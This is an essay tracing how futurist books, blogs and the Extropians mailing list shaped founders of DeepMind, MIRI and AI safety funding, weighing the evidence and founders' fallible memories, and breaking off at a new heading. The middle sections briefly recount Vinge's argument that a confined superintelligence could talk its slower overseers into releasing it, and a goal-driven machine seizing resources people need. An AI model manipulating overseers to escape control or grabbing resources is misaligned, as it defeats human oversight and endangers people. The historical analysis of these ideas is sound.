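# How popular futurist writing recruited the people who founded frontier AI labs and safety organizations

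## What futurist writing is, and what counts as being recruited by it

Around 2001 Shane Legg, a software engineer in his twenties, read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book about computers catching up with human intelligence. Legg went back to university to study AI, and in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. In 2023 he told TIME that the book was the source of his forecast of when machines will match people, and he later gave Dwarkesh Patel more detail in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*.

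Other founders, researchers and funders in AI tell similar stories about a book, a mailing list or a blog. They were reading futurist writing, which means books, essays, fiction and online posts for general readers about where technology is taking humanity. Legg's doctoral thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", covers some of the topics Kurzweil wrote about, but it doesn't count because Legg wrote it for specialists. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a borderline case because it came out of academic research at Oxford and then became a bestseller. It counts as futurist writing because so many of its readers were not academics.

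### The vocabulary

Much of this writing is about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term first, in 1997, and Legg came up with it independently in 2002. No single test would settle whether a machine qualifies. Legg described a two-stage check to Patel. Testers first give the machine a very broad set of tasks and compare its results with people's. Then a group of people looks for anything that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they find nothing, Legg would probably call the machine AGI.

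A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. One proposed route to it is an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement speeds up the next. The singularity is the predicted point at which machines smarter than people bring change too fast to foresee. Kurzweil uses the word more loosely. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he described a time when computers "change who we are", which he has dated to 2045. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it could pass for a person in conversation.

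An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's future potential, for example under a tyranny that can never end. Alignment, the proposed remedy for such risks from AI, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some writers define it differently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field's aim as AI that acts "in accordance with human values". The two definitions conflict when the user is a criminal, because a perfectly obedient system would help with the crime.

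The Rationalists are the community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Yudkowsky is an American who writes about AI and clear thinking. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. It began with causes such as malaria nets and has become a main source of AI safety funding. Many effective altruists, though far from all, accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority.

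### The organizations

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, which merged with another Google team in 2023 to become Google DeepMind. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older than all of them. Yudkowsky founded the nonprofit in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it became an early center for alignment research. Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a small Oxford research group studying big-picture questions about civilization. It closed on 16 April 2024.

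Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced its new name, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It is the main funder of Transformer.

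### Four effects a text can have

To say that a book recruited somebody is shorthand. Someone reads, and then any of four things may follow. The examples below are invented.

The mildest effect of futurist writing is to introduce an idea. For example, a chemistry student might read a paperback and learn that some people expect machines to redesign themselves, talk about little else for a week, and still become a chemist.

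Futurist writing changes a reader's career or donations only if it leads to a decision the reader would not otherwise have made. For example, a programmer at a bank might finish a book about AI, turn down a promotion and apply for a doctorate in machine learning, or a retired dentist might move a yearly gift of $5,000 from a hospital to an AI safety charity. Most people mean this kind of effect when they say a book changed their life. It is also the hardest to establish, because the programmer may already have been bored with banking.

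Futurist writing can connect people without changing anyone's mind. For example, two strangers who already expect AGI might argue in the comments under a blog post, meet at a readers' dinner and start a company two years later. The post gave them the place they needed to find each other.

A text can supply terms even to people who never read it. A lawyer at an AI company might draft a safety policy around "existential risk" because colleagues use the phrase, without knowing which book popularized it. The policy would then have a section on human extinction but none on, say, discrimination in hiring software.

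Real cases mix these. Legg told Patel that he got two ideas from Kurzweil's book, that computing power would grow exponentially for decades and that the world's data would too. He inferred for himself that this growth would reward anyone who found algorithms able to use it, and that by the 2020s researchers could train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. According to TIME, Legg then took his forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. So the book gave Legg ideas directly, but if it changed his career, it did so only through inferences he made himself.

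*What AI researchers read*, a pilot study by the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, gives some independent support for sorting influence in this way. It draws on interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and identifies six roles for literature, including influencing career choice and helping to form communities. One researcher named Isaac Asimov's robot stories as a key reason for wanting to work in cognitive robotics. Another worked at a research centre with communal areas named after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and took the names as a hint about what to read. A third, in network technology, recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* had made his team want a cooler interface but had not given them their research ideas.

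Twenty interviews can show that these effects occur, but not how often. In *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (2022), Dillon writes that claims of direct influence are rare and often turn out to be apocryphal, or less clear-cut than they seem. Her example is the communications satellite. Arthur C. Clarke set out the idea in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often credit his fiction.

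Books often reach people through friends, which makes it harder to tell what recruited them. Jasper and Poulsen (1995) surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters in the United States and distinguished two routes into a movement. Some people join through friends, family or fellow activists. Others are strangers to the movement who respond to a message, often one that shocks them morally. This second route was common among the animal rights protesters. Taking a job at an AI company is very different from joining a protest, but the same distinction applies. If a friend gives someone a book and also introduces them to their future employers, people may credit the book for recruitment that was due to the friend.

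### Ranking the evidence

For the question of whether a particular text moved a particular person, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Posts and emails of the time. They preserve what someone wrote before anyone knew how things would turn out. People do pose in public posts, though, and private emails often surface only because somebody gains by releasing them.
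2. Sworn testimony. A witness who lies risks prosecution, and opposing lawyers can press on weak points. But witnesses speak years after the event, often with a stake in the case, and lawyers have little reason to ask what anyone was reading.
3. Later interviews. The speaker was there, but nobody penalizes a mistake and the interviewer has seldom seen the old emails.
4. Journalists' reconstructions. A good reporter plays several witnesses off against each other. The underlying material is still mostly interviews, and readers rarely get to see it whole.
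5. Surveys. A ticked box explains very little about any one founder. Surveys become far more useful when the question is how common an experience is, which matters for the many people who joined the field later.

Many documents fit more than one of these categories. Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) is an insider's history that he warns "will not be unbiased, nor complete", but it also quotes a progress report from April 2006 and cites archived web pages. One such page supports his date for the launch of Overcoming Bias, November 2006, so that date deserves more trust than his judgements about what the institute achieved.

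### Why founders' memories may mislead

Legg's forecast shows how a record from the time can correct a detail in a later recollection. In 2023 he told TIME that he had predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 more than two decades earlier, and had not changed his mind since. But *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post he wrote at the turn of 2010, gives his prediction "for the last 10 years" as 2025. He got 2028 when he tried to write his beliefs down as a probability distribution. 2025 was still about the most likely year, but the chance he gave to the 2030s pulled the average up to 2028. He was therefore right in 2023 that he had long forecast human-level AI for the 2020s, but he attached a later figure to the original prediction.

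The post doesn't confirm that the book influenced Legg's forecast. He mentions Kurzweil only to say that he had long been a bit sceptical of one of Kurzweil's claims about the growth of computing power. His silence about the book proves little, since a yearly forecast wouldn't normally include a reading history. Counting back ten years from the post also puts the forecast at about 1999 or 2000, while Legg dates the beliefs he took from the book to "around 2001". Both dates are approximate, but if he made the forecast before reading the book, the book can't have caused it.

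Research on memory gives reason to expect slips of this sort. Cassar and Craig (2009), in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity*, followed 198 Americans who tried to start a business and gave up. During the attempt, interviewers asked them how likely the business was to get going. After they quit, they recalled that likelihood as 18.5 percentage points lower, on average, than they had originally said. The founders of AI labs did get their ventures going, and Cassar and Craig note that earlier experiments generally found more hindsight bias after failure than after success. The study is therefore a reason for caution about founders' memories, but it doesn't measure how wrong those memories are.

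Philosophers have a related worry that life stories may be false, because people select, interpret and reconstruct events when they tell them. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, agrees that people do this but denies that the result must be false. According to the research she draws on, memory often condenses several similar experiences into one. A founder who spent two years reading a dozen books and blogs might then sincerely remember a single book as the one that changed their thinking.

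Interviews are still useful evidence. *Can Retrospective Reports Provide Accurate Job History Information?*, a paper on the work histories of older adults, summarizes survey research as finding that people generally report events in their own past reliably. Reading a certain book in one's twenties and starting a doctorate in 2003 are events, but the claim that the book led to the doctorate is an interpretation, which leaves much more room for error.

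Self-interest can also distort how people interpret their own past. A founder who saw AGI coming twenty years early looks far-sighted to investors and job applicants, while someone whose company now keeps its distance from a movement has a motive to forget the movement's blogs. Organizations' accounts can be distorted in the same way. Coefficient Giving says that it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety beginning in 2015. By then MIRI had existed for about fifteen years. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, a researcher who would only agree to work on it part-time because he feared harming his career. Coefficient Giving can fairly claim to have funded the field on a new scale, but not to have started it.

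The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of testimony from readers who never went into AI. Reporters interview founders, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed practising researchers, but nobody seeks out the people who read Kurzweil, were unmoved and went into other work. People already drawn to computers are also more likely to pick up such a book. Suppose that 100,000 people read it and 50 of them end up working in AI. All 50 may truthfully say that they read the book first, whether or not it made a difference. Measuring its effect would require a comparison with another 100,000 people of the same age, education and interests who never read it. If 50 of those also end up in AI, the book recruited nobody into the field, and if only 10 do, it recruited about 40.

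## Before 2000: the singularity books and the Extropians mailing list

When Shane Legg read Kurzweil's book around 2001, the idea of machines that design better machines was more than forty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the explosion might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the fear further back, to Turing, who in 1951 expected machines at some stage "to take control".

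### Good's argument and its hidden premises

Good gave the argument its usual form in 1965, in a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
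4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity* but stops before the proviso, which makes Good sound more carefree than he was. But Good was optimistic about timing. He thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he wrote that the survival of man depended on building it early.

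Good's argument is simple, but it depends on several premises he left unstated. It is therefore not a proof, although a Gizmodo article about him calls it "a simple and elegant proof". One of the premises is that intelligence is a single quantity, so that a person, a machine and the machine's successor can all be placed on the same scale. Chalmers thinks the argument can work without this premise if it is made about programming ability alone, as long as better programmers can build proportionately better programmers. But then only programming ability, and whatever rises with it, is sure to explode. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with programming ability than that the ability to be happy would.

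The most important premise is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's four steps are equally consistent with two very different cases. In one, every machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and after 50 generations the newest machine is about 117 times as intelligent as the people who started the process. In the other, which Chalmers describes, a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above the human starting point.

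Good also gave no timetable, and if each generation of machines took a century, the result would hardly be an explosion. Chalmers treats speed as a separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the chip designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. This assumes that the designers never have to wait for a factory or an experiment, and physical limits would stop the process well short of infinity. Finally, somebody has to build the first machine, and a war, a ban or lack of interest could prevent that.

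### Vinge, Drexler and Moravec

According to Chalmers, academics mostly ignored Good, and the discussion continued in internet forums, popular books and workshops. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, did much to move it there. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers, printed a version that winter.

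Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it could emerge in a computer, in a network that "woke up" together with its users, in people so closely tied to their machines that they counted as superhuman, or in human brains improved by biologists. He thought linking people with computers was probably easier than building pure AI. He had hoped it would also be safer, but admitted that he couldn't show it was.

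Vinge came to the idea partly through writing science fiction. Writers of technically careful science fiction try to work out what machines will do, and Vinge described them running into "an opaque wall across the future", because an author can't write convincingly about characters far more intelligent than any author. His own stories stay close to that limit. In "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a chimpanzee with a link to a computer escapes from a laboratory. In "True Names" (1981), hackers in a shared virtual world face an enemy who always takes a long time to reply. The enemy turns out to be a program with something like a human mind, running on hardware too slow for conversation.

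Vinge also argued against Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the prospect of building things atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence was near and a threat. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could physically confine superhuman machines or constrain them with built-in rules, inspect what they produced, and use it safely.

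Vinge argued against physical confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He also argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favor the dangerous version. The confinement argument works only if the prisoner wants to get out and the masters act on the advice. The argument about rules depends on how much safe rules would reduce a machine's ability, and Vinge offered no evidence on that.

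He thought a ban was hopeless for the same competitive reason. Forbidding such machines, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He considered extinction one possible outcome, and perhaps not the scariest. But he also told his audience that people had the freedom to "establish initial conditions", even if nobody knew which ones. This is the most important part of the essay for recruitment. A reader who believes the singularity is inevitable might otherwise carry on as before, but believing that the people who start it can affect how it goes is a reason to be one of them.

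Vinge did say what would prove him wrong. In August 1992, the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted robotics researcher Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. The estimate came from Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a book that welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's descendants. A minority thought single neurons might do far more computing than people generally believed, so that computers at the time could be ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever wake up.

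### Kurzweil's arithmetic

Kurzweil, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), turned this sort of estimate into a sum that any reader could check. The human brain, he wrote, has about 100 billion neurons, and each has about 1,000 connections to its neighbors. That makes 100 trillion connections. Each can do about 200 calculations a second, so the brain does

100 billion × 1,000 × 200 = 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second.

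He had used the same figures in an essay, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. In the book he called the total a conservatively high estimate and noted that other estimates were ten to a thousand times lower.

Kurzweil then calculated when $2,000 would buy as much computing power as the brain has. In 1997, it bought special-purpose chips that could do about 2 billion connection calculations a second. By his estimate, the brain was 10 million times faster, a gap of a little over 23 doublings. He assumed one doubling a year, which put the date at 2020.

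The arithmetic is correct, allowing for some rounding. The calculation was for $2,000 of chips, but Kurzweil then referred to a $1,000 computer, which would need one more doubling and so one more year. For an ordinary personal computer without the special chips, he got 2025. In a separate calculation, he estimated that $1,000 would first buy as much memory as the brain has in 2023, though his own inputs give 2024. He allowed that he might be "off by a year or two".

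An error in the brain estimate moves the date surprisingly little. A factor of 100 is only 6.6 doublings. Suppose each neuron has 100,000 connections, not 1,000, and everything else stays the same:

| Inputs | Year in which $2,000 of chips match the brain |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own | 2020 |
| Brain does 100 times as much computing | 2027 |
| Brain does 100 times less computing | 2014 |
| Computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months | 2032 |
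| Brain does 100 times as much, and doubling takes 18 months | 2042 |

So a reader could be badly wrong about the brain and still predict a date within a working lifetime. The rate of doubling matters much more, and Kurzweil's support for it was weaker. He argued that chipmakers could double both the number of processors and their speed every two years, which quadruples total computing power and is equivalent to one doubling a year. He also pointed out that doubling had taken three years in the early twentieth century and two in the 1950s. But he expected the shrinking of transistors, which drove this growth, to end by about 2020. After that he relied on his Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that evolutionary processes, including technology, keep speeding up. He thought new kinds of circuit would take over in time.

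The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil wrote that an intelligent machine needs the right formulas, knowledge and computation. He thought researchers already had the basic types of formula and that machines could learn most of the knowledge, so he allowed nine years between machines matching the brain's computing power and passing the Turing test in 2029. Vinge was more cautious and expected the software to involve "lots of false starts". In 2010, Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide to dates. But readers who shared Legg's conclusion about the value of new algorithms had a reason to start working on the missing software.

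### The Extropians

People who had read these books could find each other on the Extropians mailing list. Its founders, two young men who had renamed themselves Max More and Tom Morrow, started a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. According to Reboil's *Extropy* page, More reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue, still under his old name of Max T. O'Connor, and Moravec later wrote for the magazine. The pair set up the Extropy Institute in 1990, with the futurist FM-2030 as third founding member. By then the group had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred, according to *The Subculture*, an account of the group. The email list began in 1991, according to the Extropy Institute.

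In July 1996 More sent subscribers the movement's creed. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and an Extropian as someone who wants more of it. He set out five principles:

- Boundless Expansion: more intelligence and an unlimited lifespan, with no permanent limits, political or biological.
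- Self-Transformation: constant improvement of one's own mind, body and character.
- Dynamic Optimism: confidence in the future that leads to action, as opposed to faith that somebody else will provide.
- Intelligent Technology: using science to overcome the limits set by biology and culture.
- Spontaneous Order: a preference for markets and voluntary cooperation over central control.

AI was only one interest among many. The *Principles* includes it in a long list of technologies, alongside genetic engineering and migration off the planet, and More attributed belief in a singularity only to "some of us". He favored "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but didn't want anyone to stifle them, and the fifth principle left little room for a government agency to do so. The first ten titles on his closing reading list include *Engines of Creation*, *Mind Children* and Ayn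 Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, and "True Names" comes further down. The books led people to the mailing list, which in turn recommended them to newcomers.

Outsiders found the group entertaining. *Wired* ran "Meet the Extropians" by Ed Regis in October 1994. Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* is also among More's first ten titles. McClellan (1995) called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the London *Observer*. McClellan had met a man named Jay Prime Positive, who discussed what sort of body he would like after uploading his mind to a computer. The *Wired* article brought in newcomers, though it's hard to say how many. More wrote in July 1996 that many newer subscribers may never have read the *Principles*, which is consistent with an influx but doesn't show where the newcomers came from. More (1997) reported in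 *BOOK/SOC*, after a party at *Wired*, that extropianism was well known around the magazine's offices and had "quite a few fans".

The list's traffic varied widely. NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, reported only 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June 1994 and remarked on how quiet the list had become. The later archive, which begins in 1996, is far busier. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts it at about 130,000 messages by 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or some 45 messages a day. Its list of notable members, taken from Wikipedia, includes Drexler, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the economist Robin Hanson, WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange and Nick Bostrom, who would later write *Superintelligence*. Some of them may have posted very little, but a teenager with a modem could argue there with people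 whose books were on the reading list.

### What the list argued about AI

Yudkowsky was one such teenager. On 28 November 1996, aged 17, he wrote to somebody who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, and copied the letter to the list. In *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, Yudkowsky (1996) complained that other subscribers had talked about introducing him to the group but nobody had done it. Yudkowsky sent him a forecast to try to recruit him.

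He wrote that computers double in power every eighteen months. Once programs as good as human researchers design the computers, each doubling lets the programs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. The doublings take eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and so on, for a total of three years. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second, five times Kurzweil's figure, and the computers of the time at 10¹². By his estimate, closing that gap would take almost 17 doublings, or 25 years, and the three further years brought the date to about 2025. "Human history ends in less than thirty years", he told his correspondent. He had given the date as 2021 in a web essay of the same year, which Chalmers cites. He acknowledged that all this was rough, and called the arguments in the letter "totally implausible" as they stood.

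The next thread was about whether such machines would be dangerous. On 3 December a subscriber posting as Twirlip objected that nobody can extend a curve and assume it keeps going, since intelligence might level off at some universal point. The title of the thread, "Singularity-worship", gives an idea of the tone. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, answered with a theory of how minds use goals, and went on to argue that superintelligences would be ethical:

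1. People justify most goals by other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch.
2. The chain ends in goals that evolution or upbringing supplied, and these have no justification of their own.
3. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore look for one that justifies itself, which he called the Meaning of Life.
4. If there is such a goal, it is the same for every observer.
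5. A superintelligence would question its goals automatically, find this one and act on it.

It followed that programmers shouldn't build in anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, because fixed rules could get in the way and backfire. Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that there was no such goal. He argued that superintelligences would know if human lives had objective meaning. If human lives had none, he wrote, "I - ethically speaking - don't care if we get ground up for spare atoms."

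On 28 December another subscriber raised the danger more bluntly. This person wrote that, with an IQ of 160, they found other people a daily annoyance, and that an AI with an IQ of 1,600 would need great patience not to start Armageddon to make it stop. Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI: Unimaginative extrapolations*, dismissed this as a failure of imagination. He compared it to describing heaven by working out how much higher its walls are than the Great Wall of China. He had a point, since a machine needn't share human irritability. By the same reasoning, it needn't share human kindness either, but he hadn't yet applied that reasoning to his own argument.

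### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade and educated himself, partly on science fiction. In an autobiographical web page from around 2000, he traced his choice of career to a single passage by Vinge, which he had read at 16 in the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. In it, Vinge explains why he couldn't write the obvious sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a human with the same enhancements as the story's chimpanzee.

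This recollection dates from about four years after the events, so it is fresher than most founders' accounts. The messages of 1996 support part of it. Yudkowsky called superintelligences "Powers" and wrote of a "Transcend", both terms from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). The name Twirlip also comes from the novel, where it belongs to a character who posts on a galactic message board. Vinge's fiction had clearly given these people a shared vocabulary. It is harder to establish that it led Yudkowsky to his career, because he was already the kind of 16-year-old who read Vinge, and Drexler or Moravec might have had the same effect a few months later.

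He believed superintelligence would be good, so he wanted it soon. He told the list that his purpose in the meantime was to "Find the Meaning via Singularity". In 2000 Brian and Sabine Atkins, a couple with money from the internet boom, paid for him to work on superintelligence full-time, and the three of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute originally aimed to build a self-improving AI as quickly as possible and did not yet focus on safety.

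Yudkowsky described this slow change in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in 2008. He recalled that around 2000 he began to work out how to give an AI a morality, only as a precaution in case his argument was wrong. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for designing an AI's goals. The technical work kept undermining his old argument, and he moved away from it gradually without admitting that he had been wrong. By about 2003 he had abandoned it.

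The weak point was the step from questioning a goal to abandoning it. Suppose somebody builds a machine whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, and it becomes intelligent enough to ask whether this is worth doing. Its only standard for answering is the number of digits, and giving up the goal would mean fewer of them, so the machine keeps it. It may come to understand human morality well, as a biologist understands what a wasp wants, without being moved by it. More intelligence would make it better at calculating pi and at acquiring matter and energy for computers, including what people need to stay alive.

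His fallback also failed, because in 1996 he had considered only two possibilities: either human lives have a meaning that any mind would recognize, or they have none and nothing is lost. He had left out a third, in which human lives matter a great deal to humans but a machine has no reason to care. Whoever builds the machine would then have to choose its goals, and might get only one attempt, because the intelligence explosion would soon make the machine impossible to correct.

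Yudkowsky still accepted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which was why the machines' goals frightened him. Anyone who rejects the proportionality thesis has much less reason to share either his early hope or his later fear. He didn't need a new book to learn of the danger, since Good had written in 1959 that machines must have the aim of serving people, Vinge had listed extinction among the possible outcomes, and Yudkowsky himself had laughed off a version of the worry on the list. By his own account, he changed his mind after he began trying to specify what goals a machine should have.

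The Singularity Institute kept its name and turned to safety. Some years later, two admirers of Kurzweil passed around an unofficial copy of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* with a note at the front asking anyone the book had influenced in the same way to email them. They also included links, one of them to the Singularity Institute, which they described as a think tank devoted to improving humanity's odds of a "safe, beneficial Singularity".

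## 2000 to 2010: how early readers came to found DeepMind

Legg was probably already working in AI when he read Kurzweil. According to a short biography posted on the blog dw2 (2009) before a talk in London, he trained in mathematics and then became a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialized in AI. One of them was Webmind, run by Ben Goertzel, who had been doing research on machines with general intelligence since he was 16. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he took his doctorate in mathematics partly because academic AI seemed to have so little to do with general intelligence. So Kurzweil probably didn't introduce Legg to AI, but the book could still have changed how much he expected from it, and how soon.

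### How AGI got its name

Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who had led research at Webmind, were editing a book about ambitious approaches to AI. Goertzel knew their working title, "Real AI", would cause trouble because it implied that everybody else's AI was fake. He emailed friends for ideas, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he didn't love it but liked the other suggestions even less. Springer published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence*.

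Kurzweil called roughly the same thing "strong AI". Goertzel objected to that term partly because its opposite, "weak", seemed an insult to the people who had built the chess computer Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. Goertzel had doubts about "general" too, because no real system is good at everything.

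Neither editor knew that Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, had used the same three words in 1997. His paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, draws on Drexler's books and is mostly about war. Gubrud cared whether such a system could replace human brains in jobs like running a mine or planning a battle, not whether it was conscious. He argued that a country with self-replicating factories, or with military production that AI had fully automated, could multiply its arsenal quickly and at little cost. Two rivals of about equal strength would each fear falling behind and feel pressure to start building first. Once both were heavily armed and in close contact at sea and in space, whoever struck first would have the advantage. Gubrud concluded that the world would ultimately need an integrated international security system.

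The earliest known use of the term is in a paper in which Gubrud warned about governments using the machines against each other. Goertzel heard about the paper only some years later. He has given both 2009 and 2010 as the year he first met Gubrud.

Goertzel then used the new name to gather people. In 2005 he began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main aim in life was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded him that AGI could solve the biology of aging, and asked him to raise money for the research. Investors weren't interested, so Klein decided he and Goertzel should first make the subject more respectable. The two ran a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, and Klein paid most of the cost. A yearly conference followed from 2008.

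Goertzel told Muehlhauser that at the workshop he realized how many AI researchers were already interested in AGI but had been hiding it to protect their reputations. They needed somewhere to meet and a term they could use in front of colleagues. Goertzel thinks his efforts had a serious effect on the field, though he admits nobody can know how it would have developed without them.

### A book and a talk

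Legg has credited Kurzweil's book in interviews with TIME and Patel. But Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's Sam Altman, that Legg points to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000.

These accounts can both be true if each explains only part of Legg's career. When Legg talks about Kurzweil, he is explaining where his forecast came from, and he can still lay out the reasoning about computing power and data. A talk could have had a different effect, such as making superintelligence seem like something a serious person might work on. The talk need not have been a warning, since in 2000 Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence quickly.

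Legg could have taken his forecast from either Yudkowsky or Kurzweil. For years he gave 2025 as the most likely date. Yudkowsky had arrived at about the same year in a 1996 letter to the Extropians list, and Kurzweil had estimated that an ordinary personal computer would match the brain by about then. In an old blog post, Legg dated his forecast to about 1999 or 2000, which fits the talk slightly better than the book, but his dates are too approximate to settle which was the source.

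By 2009 he was using ideas from both. On Halloween that year, he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to about 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a London group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, described the last of his 43 slides two days later. The slide started from three assumptions about the early 2020s:

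1. Desktop computers would do a petaflop, or 10¹⁵ calculations a second.
2. Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks, a kind of artificial neural network.
3. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

Many groups would then be building AGI modeled on the brain, and some would get results good enough to be allowed onto the largest supercomputers, a thousand times faster than the desktops. A program almost at human level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these. According to the slide, the problem was that nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

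The first assumption is the kind of hardware forecast that Kurzweil made popular, and "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term. This record from the time shows that Legg had both his forecast and his worry about safety before DeepMind existed. It doesn't establish where he first came across either idea, because he could have picked them up from other people in the nine years before 2009.

Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, recorded that Shane Legg was 90% confident human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg gave 2028 as the year by which it was 50% likely and 2050 as the year by which it was 90% likely. His central estimate had not changed, but he had become much less sure of the upper end. In the same interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He said the chance that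 badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg was close to Yudkowsky's institute but disagreed with its plans. Its Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize when he finished his doctorate. In 2009 he argued on his blog that the institute was relying entirely on a single design that somebody could prove safe in advance, and that this would almost certainly fail. He wanted a parent organization that worked like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams, dropping those that stopped making progress, and developing general ideas about safety in the background. When one team got close to AGI, everybody would concentrate on making its design safe. He told LessWrong that researchers could do some useful theory beforehand, but that it would be shaky until somebody knew how a human-level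 AI would work.

This argument for building AGI in order to make it safe is reasonable if progress is gradual. The plan depends on somebody noticing that a team is getting close while there is still time to do the safety work. But the Halloween slide describes a jump to superintelligence that could be sudden, which might leave very little time.

He told Patel that he had known Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, since about 2005, and that they had talked on and off about AGI safety.

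### The formula for universal intelligence

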